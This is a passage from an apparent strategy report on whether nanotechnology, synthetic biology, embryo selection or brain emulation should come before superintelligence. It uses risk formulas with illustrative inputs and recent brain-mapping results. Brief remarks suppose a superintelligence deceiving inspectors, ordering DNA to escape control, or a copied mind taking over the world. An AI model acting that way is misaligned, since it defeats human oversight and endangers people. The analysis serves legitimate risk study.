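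People might not take a dangerous technology seriously before it arrives. *Policy and Prospects*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, describes a scenario in which they mostly don't. Serious discussion of nanotechnology grows in government and the media only after a laboratory demonstrates the first assembler. By then even short-sighted funders are backing rival projects, and a French laboratory soon builds an assembler of its own. The public starts paying attention at about the same time as the race begins. AI looks rather similar. Companies spent years on large research programmes while their own leaders warned of existential risk, and Christiano still thinks none of the available fixes is reliable.

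Bostrom calls arguments of this sort "second-guessing". A second-guesser assumes that people are irrational and tries to exploit their biases to get a better response, instead of telling them the truth and trusting them to respond sensibly. One objection is that nobody can predict the results, because other people will ignore the message, distort it or use it for their own purposes. Bostrom doesn't think this objection is decisive, because a second-guesser could base plans on the near, fairly predictable effects and treat the rest as random.

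His moral objection is harder to answer. When everyone tries to outwit everyone else, they waste effort, and it becomes harder to know what anyone really thinks or to be believed when speaking honestly. That would be a particular problem for AI, where the public often has to rely on the judgement of people like Christiano who have seen more of the evidence. If people suspected these experts of exaggerating for effect, they would have good reason to ignore them.

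The footstool argument doesn't have to involve second-guessing. If nanotechnology happened to come first, people would be responding honestly to a real danger, and whatever they built might be useful again later. The argument turns into second-guessing when someone speeds up a dangerous technology, or leaves a danger in place, to frighten others into preparing for superintelligence.

### What a footstool would need

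For a lesser danger to work as a footstool, it would have to meet four conditions.

Facing a lesser challenge first helps only if people survive it in a good enough state to use what they have learned. A war fought with nanotechnology might leave most people alive but their governments too hostile to agree on anything. Yet a danger that everyone knows to be mild may not push governments into doing much. The ideal lesser challenge would be frightening enough to change how governments behave but unlikely to end in disaster.

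The lessons people learn must also transfer to superintelligence. General habits, such as letting foreign inspectors in, seem more likely to transfer than technical knowledge. A government busy with nanotechnology might also have little attention left for AI. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* warns that the concern and energy available for long-term problems are very limited.

The lesser danger has to come years before the greater one for its lessons to be useful, because people need that time to negotiate treaties and set up agencies.

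Finally, the lesser danger must not make superintelligence more dangerous. If it did, the gain in political skill would have to outweigh the damage.

Nanotechnology meets these conditions poorly. People disagree about whether humanity would survive it. Some lessons might well transfer, since both technologies could let a small group gain enormous power quickly, and inspectors would struggle to keep up with either. But a superintelligence might try to deceive the inspectors, which nanomachines don't do. Nanotechnology could also make superintelligence more dangerous by supplying much more powerful computers.

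The worst problem with putting a lesser challenge first is time. Laboratories are still placing atoms a few at a time. Meanwhile, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing no evidence that AI progress will slow within four years. For nanotechnology to come first, governments would probably have to hold AI back for decades. If they could do that, they would already have most of the coordination that the lesser challenge was meant to give them.

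Synthetic biology is a better candidate, mainly because it already exists. People could survive many of its possible accidents, though perhaps not the worst engineered pathogens. Like AI, it has many legitimate uses and is spread across companies, universities and governments, so regulating it could teach something useful about regulating AI. Screening DNA orders might also help directly, because a careful commercial laboratory might refuse to make the DNA that the AI orders in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario. This could stop a weaker AI, but probably not a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky expected to find another way. Synthetic biology also probably wouldn't make superintelligence much more dangerous, since knowing how to build a virus doesn't make AI easier to build.

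There may not be enough time even for this. If Christiano is right about the next three years, governments would have to learn from engineered disease and apply the lessons to AI faster than they usually negotiate a treaty. But they can try without anyone speeding up a dangerous technology or hoping for an outbreak. Governments already have good reasons to defend against engineered pandemics, and they could design the inspections and agreements to be useful for AI too.

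## The case for enhanced humans or brain emulations first

Practice with a lesser danger might make governments better at cooperating, but it wouldn't make anyone better at the technical work of controlling a superintelligence. Some people would therefore start with a technology that makes researchers more capable. Genetic enhancement would produce more people as clever as today's best scientists, and perhaps some who are cleverer. Whole brain emulation would produce working software copies of particular human brains, which might run faster than the originals and in large numbers.

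### Why smarter people might help

Smarter people would also build AI faster, leaving less time to work on the control problem. Bostrom argues in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* that this may not matter. Suppose that at the present pace people would reach superintelligence in forty years, and control researchers would have a hundred good ideas by then. If everyone thought twice as fast, superintelligence would come in twenty years, but the researchers would still have had a hundred good ideas by then.

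Although enhancement looks neutral so far, Bostrom thought it would help. Building AI involves a lot of trial and error, so a less gifted team can partly compensate by running more experiments. He thought the control problem left less room for that, so progress on it would depend more on exceptional ability. Smarter people are also more likely to notice a danger that exists only in theory. And when superintelligence arrived, they would be better at applying whatever methods existed and improvising the rest.

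His point about trial and error is weaker than it was in 2014, because control research has become much more experimental. Researchers now train a model, look for bad behaviour, change the training and look again. Brilliant people would design better experiments, but they would still have to wait for the results. The last step, controlling an actual superintelligence, may still depend on theory, though.

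Yudkowsky was sceptical about enhancement in his 2008 chapter. He pointed out that the brain didn't evolve to be upgraded, and that its parts work only within narrow limits. Changing the balance of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons can be enough to bring on schizophrenia, so an enhanced person might not stay sane. He also expected AI to be easier. Building a Boeing 747 from scratch is hard, he argued, but enlarging a living bird to that size in stages, without killing it, would be harder.

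These doubts are strongest for drastic changes. A child who inherits an unusual number of ordinary gene variants that favour intelligence is still well within normal human biology.

Yudkowsky has since become much keener on enhancement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and suggest using the time to make humans smart enough to find a solution. This isn't quite a reversal, because in 2008 he doubted that enhancement could outpace AI development, which a halt would stop.

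### What embryo selection could add

Embryo selection is the method of genetic enhancement closest to practical use. Some couples who use IVF already test their embryos for inherited diseases before choosing one. They could select for intelligence in a similar way, using a score that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Scientists wouldn't need to know how the variants work, only how they correlate with intelligence.

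Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated the possible gains in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). Their figures imply that the part of IQ a genetic score could predict varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. The expected gain from picking the best of *n* embryos is 7.5 times the average maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten embryos, that maximum is about 1.54, so the expected gain is about 11.5 points.

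| Selection | Maximum expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Less than 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Less than 130 |

These are upper limits, because they assume scientists know the effect of every relevant common variant. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that the scores available at the time would give an average gain of only about 2.5 points, with wide variation. It also found that a more accurate score would help much more than a larger number of embryos.

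A gain of 2.5 points, or even 11.5, would not transform control research if only a few couples used the method. The large gains at the bottom of the table come from repeating the selection, which would ordinarily take centuries. Bostrom describes a possible shortcut called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos, and start again. If each round took six months or less, they could complete ten generations in a few years. Nobody has done this in humans. An IQ 130 points above average is also so far beyond anything psychologists have measured that the number doesn't mean much.

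In any case, the children would have to grow up. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allowed five to ten years to gather the genetic data, ten for the practice to become common, and another twenty to twenty-five for the children to reach a productive age. That adds up to between 35 and 45 years, or roughly 2050 to 2060 if one counts from the book's publication. A determined government could skip some of the wait for public acceptance, but it couldn't skip childhood. Changing the genes of adults would avoid the delay, but doctors would have to insert the new genes into a huge number of brain cells, and the brain would already have developed. (Some enhancement is cheap and available now. Adding iodine to salt prevents a common cause of lifelong intellectual impairment for a few cents per person a year.)

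Enhancement could also be dangerous. Bostrom mentions that a government might select for obedience and conformity in people outside the ruling clan, and he includes biomedical enhancement among the technologies whose risks a superintelligence could reduce. Anyone who wants enhancement first has to weigh these risks, as with nanotechnology, but unlike nanotechnology, enhancement offers direct help with the control problem.

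### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation wouldn't require anyone to wait for children to grow up. Engineers would make an emulation in three steps:

1. They scan a brain. This usually means preserving it after death, cutting it into extremely thin slices and imaging each slice under a microscope.
2. They interpret the images. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds where it connects to others. Engineers then combine the resulting map with models of how the different types of neuron behave.
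3. They simulate the result on a powerful computer and connect it to a virtual body or a robot.

If brain emulation worked perfectly, the original person's memory and personality would survive in software. The approach appealed to Bostrom because it would not require a theory of how thinking works. Engineers would only need to understand the brain's small parts and copy how they fit together.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons. The report contrasts an emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

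Molecular nanotechnology could make emulation much easier. Zanichelli and colleagues don't foresee any technology that could record every neuron in a living mouse brain at once, with the speculative exception of "neural dust", tiny sensors scattered through the tissue. Microscopes can't follow individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres because the tissue scatters too much light. Molecular machines might avoid this limit by recording from beside the neurons. Scanning a preserved human brain would take facilities the size of modern chip factories, with thousands of microscopes running in parallel, and nanotechnology could make these facilities cheap. It could also supply the computers needed for emulation.

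People who want emulation before AI face a problem if emulation is impractical without nanotechnology, because nanotechnology would then have to come first. People would have to survive nanotechnology, emulation and AI, in that order. The sensors and computers needed for emulation would also help anyone trying to build AI by borrowing ideas from the brain without copying it, which may be less safe than emulation.

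### Would emulations be safer than AI?

Bostrom considers three reasons to think so, and he has doubts about all of them.

People know a good deal about what human minds can and can't do, so they could probably predict what an unmodified emulation can do. But people would want to improve their emulations, and nobody knows how a human mind would respond to the changes. Careful programmers might be able to design an AI whose behaviour is easier to predict as it changes.

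Emulations might also inherit human motives, or would at least be less likely than an AI to care only about making paperclips. However, preserving a person's values may require a very accurate copy, and Bostrom expected the first emulations to be rough. An emulation could do most of a person's work and still have some dispositions that no human has. Even a perfect copy of a kind person might behave badly after becoming far more intelligent and getting a chance to take over the world.

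Finally, emulations might lead to superintelligence more gradually. A brain copied in full uses computers inefficiently, so there would be less spare computing power for a sudden jump. Emulations might also surpass humans only in speed and number at first. A slower change would give people more time to react. But it would also make it more likely that many competing groups shared power afterwards, which Bostrom doubted would be good.

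*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to this part of the book, questions whether the change would be slower, because there is an unusual reason to expect emulation to arrive abruptly. In chapter 2, Bostrom describes how this could happen. Scientists might have good scans and fast computers, but still have an error in their models of neurons that keeps the whole simulation from working. When they fix the last error, a system that had produced only something like an epileptic seizure might suddenly start to think.

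The current state of the field makes this scenario more plausible. Zanichelli and colleagues report that scientists are getting better at mapping the wiring of large brains, but for the foreseeable future will be able to record individual neurons in only a small part of those brains. Nobody can yet reliably predict a neuron's behavior from its wiring. If scientists solve that problem last, brain emulation may arrive with less warning than people expect from such a laborious technology.

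### Two transitions instead of one

People would still have to deal with AI after developing brain emulation. A mature AI could do things that a copied brain can't, such as instantly transferring a skill between copies of itself, so somebody would eventually have a reason to build one. Developing emulation first therefore means going through two dangerous transitions, one to emulation and one from emulation to AI.

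If the chance of catastrophe is *p*₁ in the first transition and *p*₂ in the second, the total is *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂, because the second risk counts only if people survive the first. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk and that the transition to emulation carries a 10% risk. Developing emulations first is then safer only if it reduces the risk of the later AI transition by more than a quarter, to below about 22%.

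Brain emulations might be able to manage the transition to superintelligent AI. A world that already had fast digital minds would be less far behind a new AI, and its emulations could be copies of exceptionally able people. They could also have a great deal of time to think. Bostrom imagines a project that develops emulation six months before its nearest competitor. If its emulations run 100,000 times faster than a human brain, each gets 50,000 years of thought in those six months. They could also make many copies of themselves and divide up the work.

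Bostrom's example requires the emulations to be cooperative, patient and interested in safety, and everybody else to leave them alone. At their speed, a one-day experiment would feel like 274 years, and a month spent training an AI system would feel like more than 8,000. These delays wouldn't slow their work on problems that can be solved by thought alone. But if control research depends on experiments with real AI systems, as much of it does now, they would make much less than 50,000 years of progress.

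Computers are also far too slow. In the most ambitious attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in China used 14,012 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion highly simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. At the slower speed, an emulation would get about a day and a half of thought in six months. It would have to run roughly twelve million times faster to reach the speed in Bostrom's example, and a faithful emulation would need more computing per neuron than this model did.

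Bostrom concluded that developing emulation first would probably make the later transition to AI safer, but that it was very unclear whether it would lower the total risk. He thought this order would appeal only to someone quite pessimistic about ordinary humans' ability to manage AI, even after allowing for the progress humans might make in the meantime.

### The danger of getting something else

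Trying to build an emulation might also produce something worse, neuromorphic AI, which borrows features of the brain without copying any brain faithfully enough to keep its motives. Emulation researchers would gather large amounts of data on how the brain works, and AI companies could use the data long before anybody had a complete emulation. Bostrom calls this kind of link "technology coupling", a term he owes to Shulman, meaning that developing one technology tends to bring another with it.

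Research on brains and animal behaviour has already contributed to AI on a small scale. Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of biological neurons, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, owes a lot to experiments on animal behaviour. Some of the scientists now mapping brains hope their work will also help AI. In Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the map, says the fly's nervous system could suggest ways to design more efficient artificial systems.

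Bostrom expected neuromorphic AI to be less safe, on average, than AI designed from scratch, because engineers can copy a mechanism without understanding it but usually have to understand one they build from nothing. Emulation also involves copying without much understanding, but an emulation would at least have a human's motives. If emulation is the best outcome and neuromorphic AI the worst, a push for emulation could produce neuromorphic AI instead, in which case people would have done better to work on ordinary AI.

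Zanichelli and colleagues mention that some people hope AI with a more brain-like structure would be easier to align with human values. That might be true if the parts copied from the brain include whatever makes humans care about each other. But a company that wants better performance has little reason to copy those parts.

I don't think Bostrom's ranking has worn well.

The worry about neuromorphic AI assumed that people who built AI from scratch would understand it, but the developers of today's leading systems train them on enormous amounts of data and often can't explain how they work. Neuromorphic AI would also be hard to understand, so it may be no worse than the AI that people are already building. The link between brain research and AI now matters mainly because the research could make AI more powerful sooner.

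Bostrom suggested weakening the coupling by funding better scanning instead of better models of how neurons compute. A scan is of limited use to an AI company until somebody can interpret it. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* considers a similar idea, in which scientists already have complete wiring maps of human brains when they finally understand the brain well enough to build AI like it. Emulation might then come close to a tie with brain-like AI, and with luck and very good secrecy there might be a few years in which only emulations existed. The post also notes the major complication that a wiring map leaves out a lot that an emulation needs, including the cells that support neurons and the many chemicals that alter how neurons respond.

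### How far emulation has got

When Bostrom wrote his book, nobody had emulated any brain, even that of a roundworm, which has 302 neurons and whose wiring had been known since the 1980s. The most impressive progress since then has been with fruit flies. In 2024 a large consortium published the wiring of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Two larger maps published in 2026 also include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. One, from September, covers a male fly and more than 166,000 neurons. The other, from June, suggests that copying a brain alone may not be enough. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that local circuits near the relevant body parts often control the fly's behaviour, with no single command centre in the brain.

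Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the 2024 map into a working model. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team adjusted only one number to fit the data, the overall strength of the connections. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% matched experiments.

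In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains how little of the brain model comes from measurement. The map shows only which neurons connect and at how many points. Another program predicted which chemical each connection uses, and the model gives every neuron the same threshold and timing because nobody could measure them one by one. The map also doesn't show how connections change when a fly learns. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had not released the link between brain and body, which was the new part.

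This is a useful model of some of a fly's reflexes, but it is far from a copy of a particular fly. The difference matters a great deal for safety because the case for emulation rests on preserving an individual's character. A model that reproduced behaviour but not motives would be closer to neuromorphic AI.

Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, which looks very optimistic. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece of mouse brain that scientists have mapped in detail is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. But the cost of mapping the rest is falling quickly. In the Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, cites a 2023 estimate that a complete mouse map would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to check the tracing. Schons now thinks it would take about five years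 and $100 million. Chemists can swell brain tissue until ordinary light microscopes show the connections, proteins can label each neuron with its own colour, and AI can do much of the checking.

A human brain is about 3,000 times larger than a mouse's. If costs rose in proportion, mapping one at Schons's price would cost about $300 billion and produce only a wiring map. The largest piece of human brain imaged in such detail is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a whole brain. When it was first released, people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The 2025 report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Its short companion, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could arrive within the decade. Schons expects a human emulation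 in the next few decades, but not in the next few years.

### Whether this order is still available

Bostrom pointed out that speeding up emulation would make it arrive first only if AI would otherwise have arrived slightly sooner. In 2026 AI's lead is much larger than that, and emulation researchers are still working out which details of a fly's brain they need to copy. More money for emulation would probably not close a gap of decades, and some of the results would help AI development.

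AI might close part of the gap by speeding up brain research, as it already has by tracing neurons, but the physical work limits how much time it can save. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that chemically preparing a brain takes at least several weeks even with unlimited automation, and that the time for the rest depends on how much equipment is available. Several weeks is short enough that a superintelligence might well produce emulations soon after it arrived, but the emulations would not have come first.

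The same post argues that emulations would probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work, and that the case for their safety is weak. It says most of their value lies in a narrow scenario where a worldwide moratorium delays AI until emulation is ready, and emulations then greatly reduce the risk. Schons, who began studying emulation mainly to make AI safer, has also become less sure that it will, given how fast AI is moving.

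Timing is also a problem for enhanced humans. Even if couples began selecting embryos on a large scale tomorrow, the children would not be doing research until the late 2040s, and Christiano is worried about the next three years. Putting either enhanced humans or emulations first therefore depends on a decades-long halt to AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

A halt that long would take extraordinary cooperation, whether the aim was to enhance humans first or to develop nanotechnology first. Of the two, enhancement seems a better use of the time, because smarter people could work directly on the control problem. Enhancement also seems more promising than emulation, since it builds on methods that fertility clinics already use and doesn't require people to survive a transition to digital minds before they face AI. But its gains may be small unless iterated selection works, and if the halt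 broke down after ten years, the oldest enhanced children would still be in primary school.

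## A calculation of when each order is safer

The dispute over order comes down to how dangerous each technology is and how much each changes the danger of the other. Putting these into a formula shows what each side would have to prove. The calculation is this report's own illustration, and its inputs are invented. It uses four quantities:

- *s* is the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if it comes first.
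- *s′* is the same chance if superintelligence comes second, after people have survived the other technology.
- *n* is the chance that the other technology causes an existential catastrophe if people face it unaided.
- *r* is the multiple of *n* that remains once superintelligence exists. If *r* is 0.1, superintelligence removes nine-tenths of the danger. If *r* is above 1, it makes the danger worse.

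Humanity has to get through both transitions. With superintelligence first, its chance of survival is (1 − *s*)(1 − *rn*). With the other technology first, it is (1 − *n*)(1 − *s′*). The second order is therefore safer only if

*s′* < 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *rn*)/(1 − *n*)

The right-hand side is the break-even value. If nanotechnology does nothing about the dangers of superintelligence, as Yudkowsky argued, *s′* equals *s*, and superintelligence should come first whenever *r* is below 1, however large *s* is. The footstool argument amounts to claiming that *s′* is lower than *s*, and the formula gives how much lower it has to be.

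| Situation | *s* | *n* | *r* | Break-even *s′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is the greater danger | 30% | 5% | 0.1 | 26.7% |
| The other technology is the greater danger | 5% | 10% | 0.1 | None |
| Superintelligence doubles the other danger | 30% | 5% | 2 | 33.7% |
| Superintelligence is the greater danger, but putting it second takes 20 more years | 30% | 5% | 0.1 | 25.2% |

In the top row, humanity's chance of survival is 69.65% with superintelligence first. With the other technology first, it is 66.5% if people learn nothing from the experience. But only a modest cut in the risk from superintelligence, from 30% to 26.7%, through better institutions would make the two orders equally safe.

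When the other technology is the greater danger, developing superintelligence first is safer, however much a delay would reduce its risk. This order gives a 94% chance of survival. The other order gives at most 90%, even if superintelligence is then perfectly safe, because people have already faced a 10% risk from the other technology.

Superintelligence might double the danger from the other technology, for example by helping many people design weapons before anyone had built defences. It would then be better to face the other technology first, even if nobody learned anything from doing so. That order would still be better if it slightly raised the risk from superintelligence, up to 33.7%.

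The bottom row allows for the time the footstool order might take. It assumes a risk of 0.1% a year from everything else, which over 20 years multiplies the chance of survival by about 0.98. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same figure for the present day, following an estimate by the economist Nicholas Stern. That figure may be too low for a world that is holding AI back. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), slowing AI prolongs people's exposure to existing models. At 1% a year, the break-even value would fall to about 10%, and the lesser challenge would have to remove two-thirds of the risk from superintelligence.

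### How much a lesser challenge has to achieve

If delay costs nothing, the formula can be rearranged to give the proportion by which the lesser challenge must cut the risk from superintelligence:

(1 − *r*) × *n*/(1 − *n*) × (1 − *s*)/*s*

The last term shrinks as *s* grows, so the more dangerous superintelligence is relative to the other technology, the smaller the proportional benefit a footstool must bring. With *n* at 5% and *r* at 0.1, the requirements are:

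| Risk from superintelligence if first | Break-even risk if second | Proportional cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 90% |
| 15% | 11.0% | 27% |
| 30% | 26.7% | 11% |
| 75% | 73.8% | 1.6% |

Writers have used values of *s* across much of this range. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. Gan uses 75% for the period in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outdoing the top human experts at nearly everything, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

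This is awkward for pessimists about AI. Yudkowsky is about as pessimistic as anyone, yet given how dangerous he thinks AI is, a footstool would need to help only a little to be worthwhile. He could reply that it wouldn't help at all, or would make things worse.

If *s* is 75%, the order hardly matters. Superintelligence first gives a 24.9% chance of survival, and the other order gives 23.8% if nobody learns anything. Anyone who thinks *s* is that high should care much more about lowering it than about the order.

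Gan's model suggests that a fairly short delay could do this without any lesser danger. In one plan, a company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same development work takes an eighth of it instead of half, and much of the rest can stay on safety. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, although customers get nothing for the first two years. The plan works only if safety research is productive enough, and Gan says nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the risk.

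### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the two risks as independent, but the same faults could cause both. For example, half of all possible worlds might be careful and half careless. Careful worlds face no risk from nanotechnology and a 10% risk from superintelligence, while careless ones face 10% and 50%. The averages are 5% and 30%, as before. If nanotechnology comes first, it destroys some of the careless worlds, and the average risk from superintelligence among the survivors is 28.9%, about a point lower even though nobody has learned anything. Survivors who noticed that their world was unusually well run might wrongly credit nanotechnology.

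The technologies might also arrive almost together. If nanotechnology came only a year or two before superintelligence, *s′* would stay close to *s*. If a superintelligence developed nanotechnology within weeks, as Yudkowsky imagined, people would face a single transition, so it would make little sense to multiply two separate risks.

The formula leaves out disasters that humanity recovers from, so a nanotechnology war that killed two billion people could count as a success. If superintelligence could have prevented such a war, that would still be a reason to want superintelligence first. The war would also raise or lower *s′*.

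### Counting only the people alive now

The formula also ignores everyone who dies of ordinary causes while waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. The threshold would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

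People could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delay that would maximise life expectancy if the risk fell by a fixed proportion each year:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
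| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because fast research soon makes further delay unnecessary and too many people die waiting for slow research. Bostrom then adds discounting, a better quality of life after superintelligence, and people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have. These change the best delay, sometimes by a lot. For instance, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate with no improvement in the quality of life raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

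He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the system itself to study. He therefore advises moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing, perhaps for months or a few years, before fully deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by letting a hardware overhang build up or by leaving people exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

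Bostrom favors less waiting here than the survival formula would suggest because he assigns a much higher risk to each year of delay. With 40 years left on average, a person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is 25 times the 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe in the table of four cases. Over 20 years, about 39% of the people now alive would die. Suppose superintelligence carries a 30% risk and the other technology 5%, and that facing the other technology first takes 20 extra years. Even if superintelligence then became perfectly safe, only about 58% of today's people would live to benefit from it, compared with about 70% if it came first. From this point of view, developing the other technology first is almost never worth a delay of decades.

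An effective treatment for ageing would change this, because people would have more time to wait. In Bostrom's example, people could confidently expect the rate of ageing to fall by 90% within five years, and it might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to leaving out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says plainly that he is setting them aside, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers might take literally. Häggström also thinks the calculation misrepresents the people it does count. He expects that most people wouldn't accept a 95% risk of being killed by AI in 2030, or even a 1% risk, for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the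 consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

Häggström is right that the result depends mostly on whom we count. If future people matter as much as present ones, the yearly loss from waiting falls from 2.5% to something like 0.1%, and far longer delays become worthwhile, as under Bostrom's earlier rule. Bostrom writes in his new paper that its models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and in his preface to the online version that the analysis of existential risk "might never get done". So the paper gives existing people a reason to want superintelligence soon, but it doesn't show which order gives humanity the best chance of surviving.

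### Speed and cumulative risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner study humanity's survival using a model of economic growth. In its simplest form, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, which keeps rising. The total risk is the sum, over all levels, of the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the years people spend there. Faster growth lowers the total risk because people spend less time at every level. This holds even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one, because people have to pass through them anyway. But if technology never becomes safe, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of growth. Stopping permanently also makes a catastrophe certain, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to one if it never falls.

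Economic growth also gives a reason to hope that the risk will eventually fall. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. The yearly risk would first rise and then decline. In one example, the chance of long-run survival is about 65%, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small compared with the several points that can depend on whether superintelligence comes first or second.

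All of this concerns state risk, and the results for step risk are less clear. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing it sooner does not change that risk. But growth can increase the danger if the risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments, according to a passage from the revised paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). There may then be a safest speed, which is above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in the revision's abstract that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM, a business commentary, uses the passage to argue against slowing down in general, which goes further than the passage itself.

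The model can't be used to decide whether superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, because in it every technology speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and give an example of how badly unequal progress can turn out. In the example, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls as the inverse square of time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of time, humanity's chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If technology instead grows with time to the power of 1.5, and safety improves no faster than before, the chance is zero.

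## Whether superintelligence would reduce the dangers of other technologies

The case for developing superintelligence first is strongest if *r* is low, meaning that a superintelligence would remove most of the danger from nanotechnology or engineered disease. Nobody can measure *r* before a superintelligence exists, but AI is already changing biology, which gives some early evidence.

### Fewer accidents and fewer wars

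Bostrom gives two reasons in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* to expect a small *r*. One is that a superintelligence would be more careful than people. It would make fewer mistakes, notice more often when precautions were needed, and carry them out more competently. A well-built one might still take risks, but only wise ones. In the mousepox experiment, for example, researchers unintentionally made a virus deadlier. A superintelligence might have predicted this and advised them not to run the experiment, or at least not to publish the result.

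Advice of this kind works only in laboratories that ask for it and follow it. Much of the danger also comes from deliberate misuse, and better advice wouldn't stop a group that wants to release a virus.

Bostrom's other reason covers some of the deliberate harm. Governments build dangerous weapons partly because they fear that their rivals will, and companies skip precautions for much the same reason. A singleton would end these races because it would have no rivals. Bostrom makes this claim only for a superintelligence that forms a singleton. Without that condition, several hostile governments could each have a superintelligence that was extremely careful in the laboratory but still developed weapons as fast as possible because its owner wanted them.

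Greater competence might even make a war more likely. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group, give the example of a nuclear power that develops an effective missile defence. It could then attack without fearing retaliation. Rivals that foresaw this might attack before the defence was ready.

So *r* could be close to zero with a singleton and above 1 without one. The single figure in the calculation hides this.

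### When the other technologies come soon afterwards

"Superintelligence first" sounds as though people would have time to get used to superintelligence before they had to deal with anything else. But AI would also speed up research on everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their reasoning, with figures from early 2025, goes like this:

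1. The total research effort of humans grows by about 4% a year.
2. The computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the systems become about ten times cheaper to run at a given level of ability. Together these could multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year.
3. Once AI does as much research as humans do, the total effort will therefore grow at something closer to AI's rate.
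4. Progress won't rise in proportion, because discoveries get harder to make and researchers get in each other's way. Allowing for both, a century of progress in ten years would take about a 600-fold increase in effort. Allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment as well, it might take a 10,000-fold increase.
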